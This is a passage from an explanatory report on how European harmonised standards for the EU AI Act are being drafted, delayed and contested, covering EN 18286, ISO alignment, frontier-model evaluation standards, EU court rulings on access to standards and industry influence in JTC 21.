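Article 17 requires the recruitment company to have written procedures for testing the software before, during and after development, managing its training data, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The company also needs a plan for staying within the law when it modifies the product. If it already follows ISO/IEC 42001, it can probably reuse its internal audits, staff training and document control. It should also recognise the management-system terms in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which are listed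 separately from the AI Act terms.

EN 18286 is still a procedural standard, and it covers only Article 17. The company has to meet the Act's requirements on risk, data and accuracy separately, and JTC 21 gave risk management its own project, prEN 18228. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. He said that a product could carry the CE safety mark and still be biased (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The European standard therefore addresses the Commission's objection about whose risks count, but it does not guarantee the result for applicants.

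### Have ISO and the IEC changed their own texts?

The international standard most likely to show European influence is ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have this capability. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith describes EN 18286 as a "home-grown" European standard, but calls the logging draft "prEN ISO/IEC DIS 24970". The double prefix means that both the European and the international members vote on the text. If both approve it, a company in Brazil that buys the standard will get a text that JTC 21 also needed for the Act.

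There is no public sign that SC 42 has revised ISO/IEC 42001 because of the Act. In 2025, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to assessing how AI systems affect people and society. The guide relates to part of the Commission's objection, but they started work on it before the Act became law, and it supports assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 already required.

SC 42 would also find it hard to adopt the Act's definition of risk. ISO wants all its management standards to share the same structure and core definitions, so that a company can run its quality, security and AI management systems together. A separate definition of risk for AI would make that harder for companies everywhere, to help those that sell high-risk AI systems in Europe.

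The EU is trying to gain more influence over international standards while they are still being written. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission trains and funds experts who work on these standards so that their contributions reflect EU priorities. It also says that European standards rely on international ones where possible, and that it needs new texts only where the international ones do not fit the Act. Büthe and Mattli's work on product standards suggests that Europeans should do well in international standards committees. Yet European national bodies helped write ISO/IEC 42001, and it still did not fit European law. This may be because the committee drafted it before the Act's wording was final.

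### The standards were late, so the law waited

JTC 21 missed the deadline of 30 April 2025 set in the Commission's first request. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Christoph notes that they aimed to publish the standards by late 2026. The measures let them publish a standard after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual second vote. They also let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups.

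These shortcuts save months but take some control away from the members. Drafters often change a text in response to comments, and the second vote lets national bodies reject the changed version. A small group can also settle arguments faster because there are fewer people to object. The loss of control matters more for AI than for most products, since the drafters make choices about discrimination and privacy as well as engineering.

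The EU then postponed the duties, partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
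| Safety components in products that other EU laws regulate | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay will also reduce the number of systems the rules cover. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that a system already in service before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. The recruitment company could launch its software in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting these duties, as long as it made no significant design changes. Software companies rarely leave a product unchanged for long, so the exemption may help them less than it appears to.

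Companies can already use EN 18286 to prepare, more than a year before the first of the new dates. The Commission has also proposed changes to the whole standardisation system. Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that a draft Standardisation Regulation of 6 October 2026 would cut the average time for developing a European standard from about six years to four, allow more use of alternative technical specifications, and strengthen the EU's influence in international bodies. The Parliament and the Council still have to consider the draft.

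### Frontier models have no harmonised standard

JTC 21 works mainly on high-risk systems, and the Commission's 2025 request covers only those. EN 18286 therefore does not help OpenAI or Google show that they have dealt with systemic risk, although it could apply to them if they sell a high-risk system such as a recruitment tool.

A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could eventually replace the EU Code, which the Act treats as an interim instrument. The Commission would first have to request one. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the citation would appear in mid-2030. The Code may therefore cover many generations of models before a standard replaces it.

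The subject is also less settled than quality management, which manufacturers have practised for decades. Christoph points out that methods for evaluating models are advancing faster than formal standards. He describes a proposal by researchers at RAND for an EU task force on evaluation standards, which would ask four things of an evaluation:

- that it measures what it is supposed to measure
- that the result holds outside the test
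- that other people can repeat it
- that regulators elsewhere can use it

A private group, the AI Evaluator Forum, has written a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions, such as independence and access to the model, for outside evaluators. Christoph wants the Commission to endorse conditions based on it.

Under the Code, two developers can test for the same danger in different ways and get results that can't be compared. A standard of this kind could help, but one that fixed a single test method too early could be worse, because developers might keep running an outdated test for its legal value. It would probably be safer to standardise first what an evaluation report must contain, as Christoph suggests, and leave the choice of test open.

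Moving from the Code to a standard would also change who writes the rules. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code, and anyone can download it. JTC 21's experts come from national standards bodies, do most of their work in private, and write standards that those bodies sell.

### Two court rulings and a lawsuit

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has made that private process harder to defend. The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked. The builder, James Elliott Construction, blamed the crushed stone it had bought, and the Irish courts had to decide what a harmonised standard for such stone required. In October 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once it is cited in the Official Journal. The court also emphasised that the Commission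 has to monitor the drafting of such standards closely.

In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission, holding that people have an overriding interest in reading the law that applies to them. It did not decide whether copyright protects such standards.

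Since the citation in October 2026, the same reasoning should apply to EN 18286. The Commission argues that the reasoning does not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because these have no legal effect. Outsiders can therefore read the finished standard, but have much less chance of seeing how the drafters arrived at it.

Free access to standards threatens the funding of ISO and the IEC, because they and their national members rely partly on sales. In late 2024, ISO and the IEC asked the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision to release harmonised standards that contain their texts. But the Commission's October 2026 proposal would let people read, for free, certain standards that EU laws refer to.

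The ruling was meant to give Europeans access to their own law, but it could push European and international AI standards further apart, even where the drafters agree on the content. If ISO and the IEC expect to lose sales whenever the Official Journal cites one of their texts, they have a reason to refuse permission to use it or to charge for that permission. JTC 21 would then have to write more standards of its own.

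### Who writes the standards?

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, published figures on JTC 21's membership. Kroet reports that 54 of the 143 members worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Almost a quarter of these represented American companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society groups had 9% of the seats. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the Commission has let a private body make public policy on matters such as fairness and bias.

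However, the Commission told the Ombudsman that, in a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21's working groups. It also admitted that it has no official statistics, and the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform that the public cannot see.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' figures described themselves as independent, the share of members who do not work for companies would be 62%. A consultant may be a neutral engineer or have a large AI company as a client, and the membership list gives only the national body that appointed each person, so it doesn't show which. The campaigners want consultants to declare their clients, which would settle much of the argument.

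The Commission believes companies need a central role because the work requires their technical knowledge and they are the main users of the standards. It rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone whose employer supplies AI systems. It also pointed out that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness.

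Seats are an imperfect measure of influence because drafting takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay several specialists to attend them all. The Commission gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, but those sums cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. Companies that already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have saved money if JTC 21 had simply adopted that text, but the Commission refused. Companies' influence inside the committee is therefore limited when the Commission, which grants the legal benefit, disagrees with them.

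The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 in response to the campaigners' complaint. That January, the European Commission (2025) had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the standards' content or for how the standards bodies produced them. It later told the Ombudsman that its statement had been quoted incompletely, and accepted a duty to monitor the process in detail. On 25 November 2026 she found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission reviews the standards' substance before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to work more openly.
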